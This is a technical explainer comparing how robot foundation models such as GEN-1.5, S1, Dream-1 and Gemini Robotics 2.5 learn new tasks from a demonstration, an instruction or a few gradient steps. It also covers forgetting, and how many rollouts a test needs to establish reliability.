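Generalist compares its quick teaching methods to reminding the model of something it nearly knows, such as how to grip and twist a lid.

Research on language models supports the idea. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* summarises work reporting that these models take mostly the format and the range of possible answers from the examples in a prompt, and much less the exact link between each question and its answer. The paper also cites a study in which a language model controlled a robot directly and did no better overall when given one demonstration.

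The drawings show that a prompt can supply new information as well as cue a familiar task. A line drawing contains too much detail to guess, so BPP must have taken the shape from the demonstration. In simulation, its error on new drawings was 80.7% lower than that of a model given only a picture of the finished drawing. But BPP could already move a pen, and the tabletop experiments likewise only recombined familiar skills. Patel and colleagues say it is an open question whether a model can learn an entirely new motion from one prompt.

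The GEN-1.5 results don't include a success rate for the same ten tasks without a clip. There are only a few things a robot is likely to do with a closed jar, so a model trained on years of household recordings might sometimes open it unprompted. If the model succeeded in 40% of attempts without a clip, the clip would account for only 19 of the 59 percentage points.

Li and colleagues compared SimpleICL, which is given a video of the task, with FAST-WAM, which is given a written instruction, on eight new tasks. When the scene allowed only one task, done in one way, SimpleICL succeeded in 81% of attempts and FAST-WAM in 80%. When there were several valid ways to do the task, for instance with two plates side by side and only one to wipe, SimpleICL succeeded in 68% and FAST-WAM in 42%. A scene that allows only one option can therefore hide whether a model uses its demonstration. Huang and colleagues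 recommend changing only the part of the demonstration that defines the task and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes with it. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) similarly measures how well general-purpose vision-language models complete tasks when the researchers alter the context.

### How prompting goes wrong

Generalist says that skills learned from a prompt are more brittle than those learned from fine-tuning, although they still work after some changes in the scene. It does not describe the failures in detail, but other systems fail in ways that GEN-1.5 might share.

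A robot may copy the position shown in a demonstration instead of learning the task. Li and colleagues trained one version of SimpleICL on videos and robot recordings with nearly identical layouts. It succeeded in 80% of attempts when the object was where the video showed it and in 51% when they had moved the object. The robot reached for the old position. The version trained on mismatched layouts dropped only from 81% to 79%. GEN-1.5 handles moved objects in Generalist's videos, but the company has not published how its success rate changes with how far the object is moved.

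A robot may also perform the wrong task competently. When Patel and colleagues trained BPP on just three ways of folding a sweater, it folded the bottom up correctly in 15 of 25 attempts. In the other ten, it competently performed all or part of another fold. A model that received the instruction in words made no mistakes on this fold. Huang and colleagues warn that models with broad pretraining have strong tendencies that can override a new example. In a cluttered scene, the same movements can also fit several goals (*ICLR*, 2026), so a clip may not show what the person was trying to achieve.

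Three pauses in a demonstration raised BPP's drawing error by 24%, while slowing the demonstration by a factor of 1.25 raised it by about 6%. It makes sense for an operator to replace a hesitant recording when a new one takes only ten seconds.

Some tasks depend on forces that a clip may not record. A tight lid and a loose one look alike on video, but the person twists the tight one harder. Most prompting methods rely on images and movement, according to *Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026), which adds the changing contact forces to the demonstration.

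### The comparison with GPT-3

Generalist compares GEN-1.5 to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a title that the GEN-1.5 announcement echoes. According to Generalist, GPT-3 averaged about 45% accuracy across many language tasks after one example and up to about 65% after around 100. Earlier models had shown traces of this ability to learn from examples, but on far fewer tasks.

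Radical Ventures wrote that researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and other laboratories had called GEN-1.5 the "GPT-3 moment for robotics". Radical and Nvidia are both investors in Generalist. According to GeekPark, Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, said GEN-1.5 reminded him of using GPT-3 for the first time. He called learning a task from one demonstration the "holy grail" of robotics.

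Paxton (2026) is more careful in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, as his title suggests. He bases his case on how people give instructions. "Put away the groceries" does not specify which way the labels should face or where the milk goes, whereas a demonstration on the same hardware shows exactly how to move at each instant.

GEN-1.5 resembles GPT-3 most in how people use it. GPT-3 also made many errors, but it became important because people could give one model many different tasks by changing the prompt. GEN-1.5 offers the same convenience for short physical tasks. The two models' percentages are not comparable, because answering questions and opening jars are very different tests.

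The two models also improve in different ways. GPT-3 got better when people put more examples in its prompt, with its weights unchanged, while GEN-1.5 went from 59% to 83% through gradient steps. Radical's account obscures this difference by counting efficient fine-tuning as one of the ways GPT-3 learned from a few examples. A hundred six-second demonstrations would not fit in GEN-1.5's window, since they would last ten minutes, 20 times the window's length. Generalist has not reported what happens when the window holds two or three demonstrations of the same task, which is the closest the model's memory allows to GPT-3's few-shot test.

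## Teaching from a few minutes of data and a few weight updates

Five minutes of demonstrations are ten times as long as GEN-1.5's context window, so the model can learn from all of them only by changing its weights. To teach it to twist the lid off a jar this way, a person records the task about 50 times, and a training program fine-tunes the model on random stretches of the recordings. Generalist uses one to ten gradient steps. The model reached a 66.5% success rate on one task after a single step and averaged 83% after ten.

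### What happens in a gradient step

Each step follows the same rule:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

θ stands for all the model's weights, and L(θ) is its prediction error on one batch of recordings. The gradient, ∇L(θ), holds one number for each weight, the rate at which the error rises as that weight increases. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the minus sign moves every weight in the direction that lowers the error. If a weight is 0.5, its entry in the gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the step changes the weight to 0.498.

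Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of training steps to learn a new task. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used 4,000 steps per task to fine-tune Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 on 300 to 500 demonstrations (*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*). Each step used a batch of 128 samples spread over eight processors.

The computing saved by taking ten steps instead of 4,000 depends on the batch size used in each step, so it may not be 400-fold. Generalist says the saving is orders of magnitude but does not give its batch size. It reports that larger batches and higher learning rates improve the one-step case, which makes sense. At 100 commands per second, a minute of data holds 6,000 movement commands. A small batch might contain mostly the twist and little of the reach, and there is no second step to correct the balance.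 A single step also has to make the whole change that ten steps would share, so it needs a higher learning rate. If the rate is too high, the step overshoots, because the gradient is reliable only near the current weights.

For the ten-step results, the company used settings close to those of pretraining and did not tune them for quick adaptation, so tuning might raise the 83%.

### How far the weights move

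Ten steps of fine-tuning change GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15%, from which Generalist concludes that fine-tuning slightly rearranges knowledge the model already has. Such a small change probably makes the model use existing abilities, such as gripping and twisting, when it sees a jar, rather than creating those abilities from nothing.

The company also measured the distances between models adapted to different tasks and mapped them with the pretrained model at the center. Each task had moved the weights in a different direction. If the updates had mainly taught something common to all the tasks, such as how a table looks through the robot's cameras, the weights should have moved in roughly the same direction each time.

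Neither measurement proves the conclusion. The change is small partly because ten steps at an ordinary learning rate cannot move the weights far. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so chance alone would produce different directions. A better test would fine-tune two copies of the model on separate recordings of the same task. If the weights of both copies moved in nearly the same direction, while training on different tasks moved them in different directions, the direction would carry information about the task.

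Some weights can also change by more than the overall figure. Suppose the 0.15% is the size of the change relative to the size of all the weights, and the whole change falls on 1% of them. If the weights are all of similar size, that 1% has changed by 1.5%.

Research on language models makes the company's interpretation more plausible. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained language models and tested the altered copies on mathematics, programming, chemistry and story writing. Random changes improved scores on a task more often in larger models. When they tried many random changes, kept the best 50 copies and had them vote on each answer, the results mostly matched or beat standard training methods. The changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. Many different small changes to a large pretrained model's weights thus seem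 to turn it into a specialist at some task, and a gradient step would only need to move the weights in the right direction.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a tiny network trained to continue curves. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, small random changes made the network continue a test line in many different ways, some of them correct. Without pretraining, the same changes did almost nothing. Variety in the training data therefore seems to matter, and Generalist's recordings have plenty of it. But none of the models controlled a robot, and some of the language models' gains came from formatting answers better.

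Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Specialization after Generalization* that brief training helps because a general model has to represent far more concepts than it has room to keep apart, and training on a few related examples lets it concentrate on the concepts that matter for them. For each picture that a model had to classify, they retrained its last layer on the 50 most similar training pictures, which raised accuracy from 71.3% to 72.6%. A version that could use only about 40 of 4,096 learned concepts did equally well. However, they kept every earlier layer fixed, so the model had little opportunity to form new concepts.

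An experiment on a robot could test more directly whether the steps redirect existing knowledge. If ten steps taught GEN-1.5 household motions but not a motion missing from its pretraining data, that would support the idea. If they taught it both, the steps would be doing more than redirecting.

### Models trained to adapt quickly

Researchers had already built models that learn from one or a few gradient steps, but they trained them for it. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known method, MAML. It has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a copy of the model takes a gradient step on a few examples of task *i*:

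θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer loop measures the error of each adapted copy on other examples of its task, and then changes the original weights:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

α and β are the learning rates of the two loops. The outer loop doesn't ask how well the original weights do any of the tasks. It moves them to a place from which one more step works well. To do so it has to calculate how a change in θ alters the result of the inner step, a gradient through a gradient, which adds to the cost of training. Finn and colleagues used MAML for image classification, curve fitting and reinforcement learning.

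GEN-1.5's training had no such loops, yet Generalist found that the number of steps needed to learn a new task fell during pretraining from hundreds to tens to one. The company also did not have to sort its recordings into tasks first, which MAML requires. MAML might produce a model that adapts even better if applied to the same recordings.

Generalist suggests that its method is closer to test-time training than to ordinary fine-tuning. In test-time training, a model updates its weights for each problem it receives and discards the new weights afterwards. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues applied this to visual puzzles, each with a few solved examples, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024). They left out one example at a time, placed the others in the model's input and trained the model to solve the one left out. On 80 puzzles, a small language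 model's accuracy rose from 5% to 29%.

When Akyürek and colleagues trained on each example separately, without the others in the input, the model solved 38% fewer puzzles, so training and prompting worked better together than training alone. An operator could try combining the two with GEN-1.5 by fine-tuning it for a few steps and then placing a demonstration in its context window. The published success rates are only for each method alone.

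### A banana, a dustpan and a sheet of paper

After light fine-tuning, the model can also do things that nobody demonstrated. Generalist fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a banana instead, the robot used it to sweep the block in. With a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl.

Another model learned to put a block in a bowl from five minutes of data and a single gradient step. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the robot removed the paper, put the block in and sometimes laid the paper back on top. Models that had learned only to place one block sometimes sorted several by color or category, which a customer might not want. When a Lego brick stuck to one gripper's fingertips, the robot pulled it off with the other gripper. It also sometimes turned a jar lid with both hands, although the demonstrations used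 only one.

The five minutes of data contained nothing like the dustpan maneuver. The company also searched the descriptions of scenes in its pretraining data and found no close match, but that search could miss a dustpan in a scene described only as cleaning a kitchen. The evidence consists of selected videos, and "sometimes" could mean one attempt in three or one in fifty.

Generalist finds that improvisation is stronger with fewer gradient steps. It attributes this to the lightly adapted model staying closer to its pretrained weights, which lets it draw on a broad range of behavior when the scene differs from the demonstrations. After many steps on the same 50 demonstrations, the model would have learned little beyond sweeping with a brush.

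Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, found a similar pattern in another robot model. In a simulator, they took a model that had learned 117 tasks and fine-tuned it on about 45 demonstrations of a new task. With more gradient steps, it got worse at its old tasks. It still succeeded much less often when objects were moved or backgrounds changed than in the scenes it had trained on. After too many steps, it began to fail even in those scenes, probably because it could no longer recover from small mistakes.

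They then averaged the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ_merged = (1 − α)θ_pre + αθ_ft

Here α is between 0 and 1, and 0.5 gives the midpoint. In tests on real robots with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and camera positions, the merged models had a success rate about 40% higher than the best earlier methods and kept more of their old abilities. Averaging moves a model back toward its pretrained weights, so these results partly support Generalist's explanation. The support is only partial because wiping a whiteboard in a new room takes less invention than sweeping with a banana.

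### Choosing between a prompt, a few steps and a longer fine-tune

It makes sense to try a prompt first, because it takes one recording and in some cases works better than one to five gradient steps. If the prompt fails too often, the same recording can become the first of the 50.

Whether to record the other 49 depends mainly on how often the robot will do the task. Let T be the extra recording time, c the time a person spends dealing with one failure, and d the reduction in the failure rate. The recording pays for itself after

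n = T / (c × d)

attempts. Moving from a prompt to ten steps takes about 300 seconds of extra recording and reduces the failure rate by 24 percentage points. If each failure costs someone 30 seconds, the break-even point is 300 / (30 × 0.24), or about 42 attempts. Resetting the jar between demonstrations could double the time and therefore the number of attempts. For a task that the robot will do ten times, a prompt is cheaper.

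A longer fine-tune suits a job that the robot will repeat for weeks. Suppose an hour of data raised the success rate from 83% to 99%, the rate GEN-1 reached on other tasks with the help of reinforcement learning. It would take about 690 attempts to make up for the additional 55 minutes of recording. The formula fails where one mistake can break a product or injure someone, because such a task needs a high success rate even if the robot rarely does it.

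If objects and surroundings change from day to day, that is a reason to stop training early. A model trained for ten steps may handle the changes better than one trained for thousands, even if the second does better in the scene where the data was recorded.

### What the model keeps and what it forgets

A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the operator has to save the clip and load it again the next day. A gradient step does change them, and the change lasts until someone restores the old weights. For this reason, Harvey (2026) says in *Watch Once, Learn Fast* that the few-step method is closer to continual learning. Harvey sees keeping new skills without losing old ones as the bigger test for models like GEN-1.5.

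One way to avoid losses is to save a separate copy of the model for each task, each trained from the pretrained weights. Training on jars then cannot damage the copy that opens zips. But the robot has to load the right copy, and a job that involves both a jar and a zip has no obvious copy to use. Storage can be small if each task has only its own adapter, a small set of weights added to a fixed main model. Akyürek and colleagues found that separate adapters worked better than a shared one for visual puzzles but worse on a set of language tasks.

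The alternative is to teach one model one task after another. Zhu and colleagues did this with real robot arms and scored each task from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completing some of its stages. They trained the model both with and without replay, which mixes some demonstrations from earlier tasks into the training on each new one.

| Task, in the order taught | Taught alone | After all five, without replay | After all five, with replay |
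|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Hanging a cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| Pressing a button | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Folding a towel | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| Pushing a box | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

For replay, the researchers kept about a fifth as many old demonstrations as one task's data contains, and used them in one batch out of five. Keeping a tenth of that number still prevented almost all forgetting, but using old demonstrations in only one batch out of twenty did not.

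The results in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) are compatible with these findings, although the paper sounds more optimistic. In its simulated tasks, two pretrained models also forgot most of what they had learned when they trained without replay, but little or nothing when they trained with it. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulations understate forgetting because the tasks resemble one another and may overlap with the pretraining data.

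The simulated experiments also showed that a robot can lose a skill while its model keeps most of the underlying knowledge. When Liu and colleagues retrained a pretrained model on a task it could no longer do, it regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the steps it had first needed. A small model without pretraining usually took longer to relearn a task than to learn it the first time.

These models went through far more gradient steps than GEN-1.5 needs. If each new task moves GEN-1.5's weights by 0.15% in a perpendicular direction, the distances add up like the sides of a right triangle, and 100 tasks move them by 0.15% × √100, or 1.5%. That sounds harmless, but distance is a poor guide to forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the size of the weight change did not consistently predict how much a model forgot. The change in its outputs on the new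 task was a better predictor. They measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_a π₀(a) log(π₀(a) / π(a))

π₀(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the old and new models give to output *a*. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ. In language models, it accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a looser connection, with a correlation of 0.52. Generalist could measure this divergence for GEN-1.5 without collecting any data on old tasks, and it would be more informative about forgetting than the 0.15%.

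Shenfeld and colleagues also found that models forget more when they are trained to copy examples than when they learn from their own attempts by reinforcement learning. GEN-1.5's few-step method also trains the model to copy examples, although it stops very early.

Other researchers limit the damage by making updates easy to undo. *TTT-VLA* (2026) describes a robot model that keeps its main weights frozen and adapts during use by changing a learned prompt, a set of numbers the network receives as extra input. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests each possible update separately from the model controlling the robot and adopts it only if later observations support it. Both methods learn from the robot's own experience, not from new demonstrations. The gains in *VANE* varied with the task and the robot.

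Nobody has published a test in which GEN-1.5 learns several tasks in a row and then repeats the first. Until someone does, an operator who wants one model for many tasks should keep the pretrained weights and every five-minute recording. The recordings can be replayed during later training, and if an old skill disappears, a few gradient steps on them may bring it back.

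## Other robot models taught from one video or an instruction

Between August and November 2026, three other companies each released a robot model that can attempt some new tasks with no task data beyond a video or a sentence. Skild AI's S1 takes one video of the task. Dream Labs' Dream-1 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 take an instruction in words.

### S1: one video of a long task

Skild AI's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, told Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, that the user puts a video of a person doing the task into S1's context and the robot follows it. The model's weights stay fixed, as in GEN-1.5's physical prompting. Skild AI designed S1's pretraining for this kind of learning, whereas Generalist did not plan for its model to learn this way.

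According to Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, a demonstration is the model's only indication of which task it is doing during pretraining. The demonstration may come from a different scene, camera angle or body. To predict the right movements, the model therefore has to infer what the demonstrator wanted, which objects in its own scene correspond to those in the video, and how much of the task is done. Skild AI pretrains on teleoperation, recordings from handheld grippers, first-person video and simulation. It spends three dollars checking the quality of its data for every dollar it spends collecting it.

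Skild AI shows its S1 model doing four tasks it was not trained on: potting a plant, cooking a pancake, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. The tasks take up to ten minutes and involve dozens of steps, some unfamiliar to the model, such as digging a hole in soil or flipping the pancake.

The company published a timeline for the plant:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:54 pm | Soil, pot, watering can and plant arrive at the office |
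| 9:16 pm | The scene is ready and recording starts |
| 9:22 pm | One first-person video is complete |
| 9:27 pm | The robot starts the task |

Skild AI counts 11 minutes from the demonstration to when the robot starts work. That excludes the 22 minutes people spent moving furniture and setting up, as well as the time the robot took to do the task. Skild AI gives no success rate for this task.

Recording the demonstration took about six minutes. All 50 of Generalist's demonstrations of a short task fit in five minutes, because a demonstration lasts only as long as its task. A six-minute video is also 12 times as long as GEN-1.5's context window. Skild AI has not explained how S1 handles a video of that length, but says that later posts will describe the training in depth.

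### What S1's 66% counts

S1's published 66% success rate on unseen tasks is an average over steps, not whole tasks. When the robot failed at a step, a person fixed the problem so that the researchers could grade the next one. This is a sensible way to learn which steps are hard, but the resulting rate is a poor guide to how often S1 would pot a plant by itself.

If each step independently had a 66% chance of success, a robot would finish a 12-step job without help in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. To finish half its attempts, it would need a success rate of about 94% on each step. Skild AI's videos of long tasks suggest that S1 does better on some jobs than the 66% rate would imply, perhaps because it often retries after a mistake. The Rundown AI recommends that teams measure complete runs and interventions before giving S1 a job.

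Skild AI also estimated how many teleoperated demonstrations one video replaces. It fine-tuned a similar model that takes instructions in words on between 1 and 2,000 demonstrations of the unseen tasks. That model needed roughly 380 demonstrations to match S1's 66%, and reached 86% with all 2,000. If each demonstration took a minute, 380 would take more than six hours.

Generalist's results look very different, since fine-tuning GEN-1.5 on only about 50 demonstrations beat giving it a single prompt. The tasks explain some of this, because 50 recordings cover the variations of opening a book better than those of potting a plant. Skild AI also fine-tuned the model that takes words, not S1. S1 might need far fewer than 380 demonstrations to improve on its own 66%, and the number would matter to a customer who finds one video insufficient.

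S1 can depart from what the video shows. When a demonstration showed a watering can but the robot had only a cup of water, it watered the plant with the cup. When a demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, the robot lowered its egg in a controlled way.

To test how far the robot's scene can differ from the video, the researchers moved all the objects by up to 30 cm and turned them by up to 45°, or swapped them for others with the same use. S1's success rate fell substantially only when the new layout forced the robot to do half its actions with the other arm. It therefore helps to record the video with each object on the same side as the robot will find it.

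Skild AI had more than 60 deployment partnerships when it launched S1, according to Nvidia, whose systems the company uses for training. Skild AI formed them over the preceding ten months, so they are better evidence of demand for its earlier models than of how reliably a customer can teach S1 from a video.

### Dream-1: a new robot and a sentence

Writing an instruction takes even less work than recording a video, if the model can already act on it. Dream Labs, a group of former Nvidia researchers, launched Dream-1 in October 2026. Their *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes it as a model that people can connect to a two-armed robot over the internet and use from $3 an hour, without demonstrations from that robot. Users give it instructions such as "Hang the mug on the mug hook."

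Dream-1 is a world action model, which predicts both what the cameras will see next and how the robot should move. The same team had introduced the approach in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) with a model called DreamZero. The idea is easiest to see if the prediction is split into two factors:

p(v, a | o, ℓ) = p(v | o, ℓ) × p(a | v, o, ℓ)

Here o is what the robot observes, ℓ is the instruction, v is the coming video and a is the movements. The factor p(v | o, ℓ) describes how the scene should change, such as a mug approaching a hook. A model can learn much of this from ordinary video, and DreamZero started from a video generator trained on web-scale data. The factor p(a | v, o, ℓ) describes which movements would produce that change. It depends much more on the robot's body than on whether the object is a mug or a shirt. DreamZero generates video and movements together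 rather than in sequence, but this division explains why a new robot might need little data of its own.

After fine-tuning on 30 minutes of data from a new type of arm, DreamZero could use that arm to do tasks that weren't in its training data. Dream-1 is meant to work on a new arm without that extra data. It outputs the position and angle of each gripper and how far to open it, rather than commands for a particular arm's joints, according to Lü (吕, 2026) in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Software for the particular robot can then calculate how to bend the joints. The model's images come from one camera on the robot's head and one on each wrist.

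This common format also explains some of the model's limits. Dream-1 does not plan the path of the whole arm, so it can fail when an obstacle is in the way, a joint reaches its limit or the arm is built very differently from those it was trained on. It works only with two-armed robots that have parallel grippers, and it does not cover walking, hands with fingers or whole-body control.

World action models in general also have trouble with depth. Nvidia's *What Is a World Action Model?* warns that training on flat video can make a robot overshoot its target even when the predicted picture looks right. It also says moving a model to a robot of a different form still requires fine-tuning. Dream-1 avoids this fine-tuning for some robots by keeping to a narrow range of forms.

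Dream Labs tried the model on 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation and published up to five selected attempts for each. It also shows the model running on real robots, including the 18-year-old PR2. These examples show that the model can run on many machines, but not how often it succeeds.

Lü (吕) reports that Dream-1 scored an average of 59% per task in the company's evaluation. GEN-1.5 also averaged 59% after one demonstration, but Dream-1's figure is a task score, and the tasks and robots differ. Lü cautions that the result does not show Dream-1 is ready for long unsupervised work. If Dream-1 falls short, a user can send Dream Labs a few demonstrations and receive a version fine-tuned for that robot or task.

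Dream Labs also offers "one-shot embodiment learning". Judging by the name, a single example would teach the model a new robot body rather than a new task. For a model like GEN-1, which had to learn both, this could matter as much as a faster way to teach tasks.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5: everyday instructions

*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, on the system Google DeepMind released in November 2026, describes a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and words into motor commands, and a separate reasoning model that makes plans. In an earlier version, the reasoning model broke a job into steps and gave the action model an instruction for each (Google DeepMind, 2025). A user can therefore ask for a whole job in everyday language, and can redirect the robot while it works.

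Adapting a model to a new robot takes more preparation than giving it a new instruction. The company says people can adapt its models to any two-armed robot "in just a few hours", but does not say there whether it means hours of data or hours of work. For On-Device 2, a smaller model that runs on the robot itself, Google DeepMind (2026) specifies a few hours of data. Neither figure is the time needed to teach a model a task it cannot yet do.

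Google DeepMind tested the new model on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates from 30% to 100%, depending on the task, according to Dotson (2026) in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*.

The best-known result is a 96% success rate at packing car parts in a trial at Mercedes-Benz. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots put together kits of parts and sorted mixed metal brackets, according to *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Blanco, 2026). Blanco notes that the figure is Google DeepMind's own and that the trial has no public protocol. Without one, it is unclear whether the 96% counts single parts or complete kits, and how often people helped.

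The trial also isn't evidence of fast teaching, because the model may have learned from many hours of similar work before anyone gave it the instruction. Apptronik collects training data with Apollo 2 at customers' sites, including Mercedes-Benz, partly by teleoperation, according to Robotics 24/7's *Apptronik unveils Apollo 2 humanoid robot*. Those data go into training the Gemini Robotics models. Apollo robots also moved components for Mercedes-Benz in Berlin before this trial, according to Assembly. The 96% is therefore more comparable to GEN-1's results than to those of GEN-1.5 after a single prompt.

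### Showing and telling

Words work well for specifying which object to use, where to put it and what rule to follow. One of Dream-1's instructions, "Wipe the countertop with the blue sponge", makes it clear that the sponge must be blue. In a video of the same task, the color could be incidental. Rules for unusual cases are even harder to show. One sentence is enough to explain that cracked brackets go in a separate bin, but a video would have to include a cracked bracket.

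Seating one Lego brick on another is easier to show than to describe. The instruction "Put the red brick on the blue one" gives the goal but not how to line up the studs, where to hold the brick or when to stop pushing. Someone could demonstrate the task on camera ten times in the time it would take to write all of that down.

Whether an instruction is enough depends on whether the model has already connected the words to a movement. A robot that pressed together thousands of bricks in pretraining, for example, only needs to be told which two to join. Skild AI tested this by training two versions of a model on the same data, one that received demonstrations and one that received instructions.

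| Pretraining data | Tasks | Instruction in words | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | Seen in pretraining | 53% | 43% |
| 100,000 hours | Unseen | 9% | 66% |

With little pretraining, written instructions worked better than demonstrations on familiar tasks. As the pretraining data grew, demonstrations overtook instructions on those tasks by a moderate margin. Their advantage was much larger on unseen tasks, because a model that has never connected flipping to a movement can do little with even a clear instruction like "flip the pancake."

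Robots could probably do better than the 9% with language instructions. Skild AI chose the tasks and does not say how detailed the instructions were. A planner like Google DeepMind's might improve the result by breaking "pot the plant" into smaller actions the model has already learned. Digging in soil would still be difficult if the model had learned nothing similar.

Sometimes neither an instruction nor a video is enough. With Gemini Robotics 2, the previous version, a humanoid with fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The two instructions are equally clear, but screwing a bulb in requires lining up the thread, and the robot may need practice at that more than a better explanation.

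For many jobs, it would make sense to use both a video and an instruction. A teacher could show how one bracket fits into its tray and then say which brackets go where. Giving an instruction requires no equipment, while making a video requires the actual objects and someone who can do the job. GEN-1.5's usual demonstrations also require the handheld grippers or a robot.

The success figures below count different things, so they do not rank the models.

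| Model | Input for a new task | Teaching time | Task length | Weight changes | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5, prompted | One recording from handheld grippers or the robot | 3–12 seconds of recording | Short, mostly single actions | None | 59% of attempts on ten tasks |
| S1 | One video of a person | 11 minutes for the plant, after setup | Up to 10 minutes | None | 66% of steps on unseen tasks, with human help after failures; whole tasks not published |
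| Dream-1 | Instruction in words | Time to write the instruction | Mostly short household tasks in the examples | None, unless the user orders fine-tuning | 59% average task score |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Instruction in words | Time to give the instruction; a few hours to adapt to a new two-armed robot | Single actions to multi-step jobs | None for an instruction; not published for the Mercedes-Benz trial | 30–100% depending on the task; 96% at Mercedes-Benz |

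## Testing whether the robot has learned the task

A robot can attempt a new task seconds after someone demonstrates it, but one success is weak evidence of how often it will succeed. To find out, someone has to watch it try many times. The number of attempts needed depends on how reliable the robot must be, and a shorter demonstration doesn't reduce it.

### Setting up the test

Suppose an operator has given GEN-1.5 a clip of a person twisting the lid off a jar. Before the first rollout, the tester writes down what counts as success. "The robot opens the jar" is too vague, because the robot might open the jar but tip it over, drop the lid on the floor or take five minutes. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recall that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two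 called this a failure and one called it a success. They recommend that the person who designed the behavior write the criteria and someone else do the scoring, which exposes gaps in the wording.

The criteria should also list what the robot must not do, as Generalist pointed out when it released GEN-1. For example, tidying the table without being asked could count as a failure.

The tester then chooses the starting states: where the jar stands, how tight its lid is and what else is on the table. These choices can greatly change the measured success rate. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding models from five starting states. Both models succeeded every time from three of the states and mostly failed from a fourth. A tester who used only those three would have reported 100% success for both models, but their success rates across all five states were 72% and 80%.

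The room also affects how well a robot performs. One of those models had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, but after the lab was reorganized, it failed all eight attempts from the same starting states. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. It is therefore best to test a robot where it will be used.

In Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), testers reproduced each starting state by moving the objects until the live camera view matched an overlaid image of the intended scene. The models ran in random order, and the testers did not know which one was running. When there is only one model to test, a person who did not record the demonstration can still score the attempts. This helps because someone who works with the robot every day knows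 where to put the jar so that the robot succeeds.

Scorers also make mistakes. The Toyota researchers rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts and found a 2.3% discrepancy in the success verdicts. That hardly matters for a robot that succeeds 59% of the time, but if a robot fails in only 1% of attempts, scoring errors could outnumber failures.

Recording where each attempt went wrong helps show which movements need more demonstrations. One of the pancake-flipping models that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts, yet it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake all 23 times. The failures began when it had to lift the pancake afterwards, so its teachers should have demonstrated that movement more. For the jar, the tester could record missed grasps, slipping fingers and dropped lids separately, and also count anything broken.

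With physical prompting, an operator may be tempted to try ten clips and keep the one that works best, because trying them is easy. If all ten have a true success rate of 59% and the operator tests each with 20 rollouts, the best clip will typically score about 75% by luck alone. To get an unbiased estimate, the operator can choose a clip first and then measure its success rate with new rollouts.

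### How many rollouts a test needs

If a robot succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, it completes *n* attempts without a failure with probability *pⁿ*. Suppose the user wants 95% confidence that *p* is at least 99%. The test must then be long enough that a robot just below 99% would have at most a 5% chance of passing it:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

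The last column of the table uses GEN-1's 12.1 seconds per folded box.

| Reliability to show | Rollouts needed, with no failures | Folding time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 299 | 1 hour |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 10 hours |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 101 hours |

Real tests take longer because the 12.1 seconds do not include bringing a flat box to the robot or taking the finished one away. With GEN-1, the hour of testing for a 99% success rate was about as long as the hour of data used to teach the task. When the robot is taught with a 12-second demonstration, the same test takes 300 times as long as the demonstration.

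Poor performance shows up much faster. A robot that succeeds 59% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so a tester can usually rule out 99% reliability within minutes and keep the long test for robots that may be good enough.

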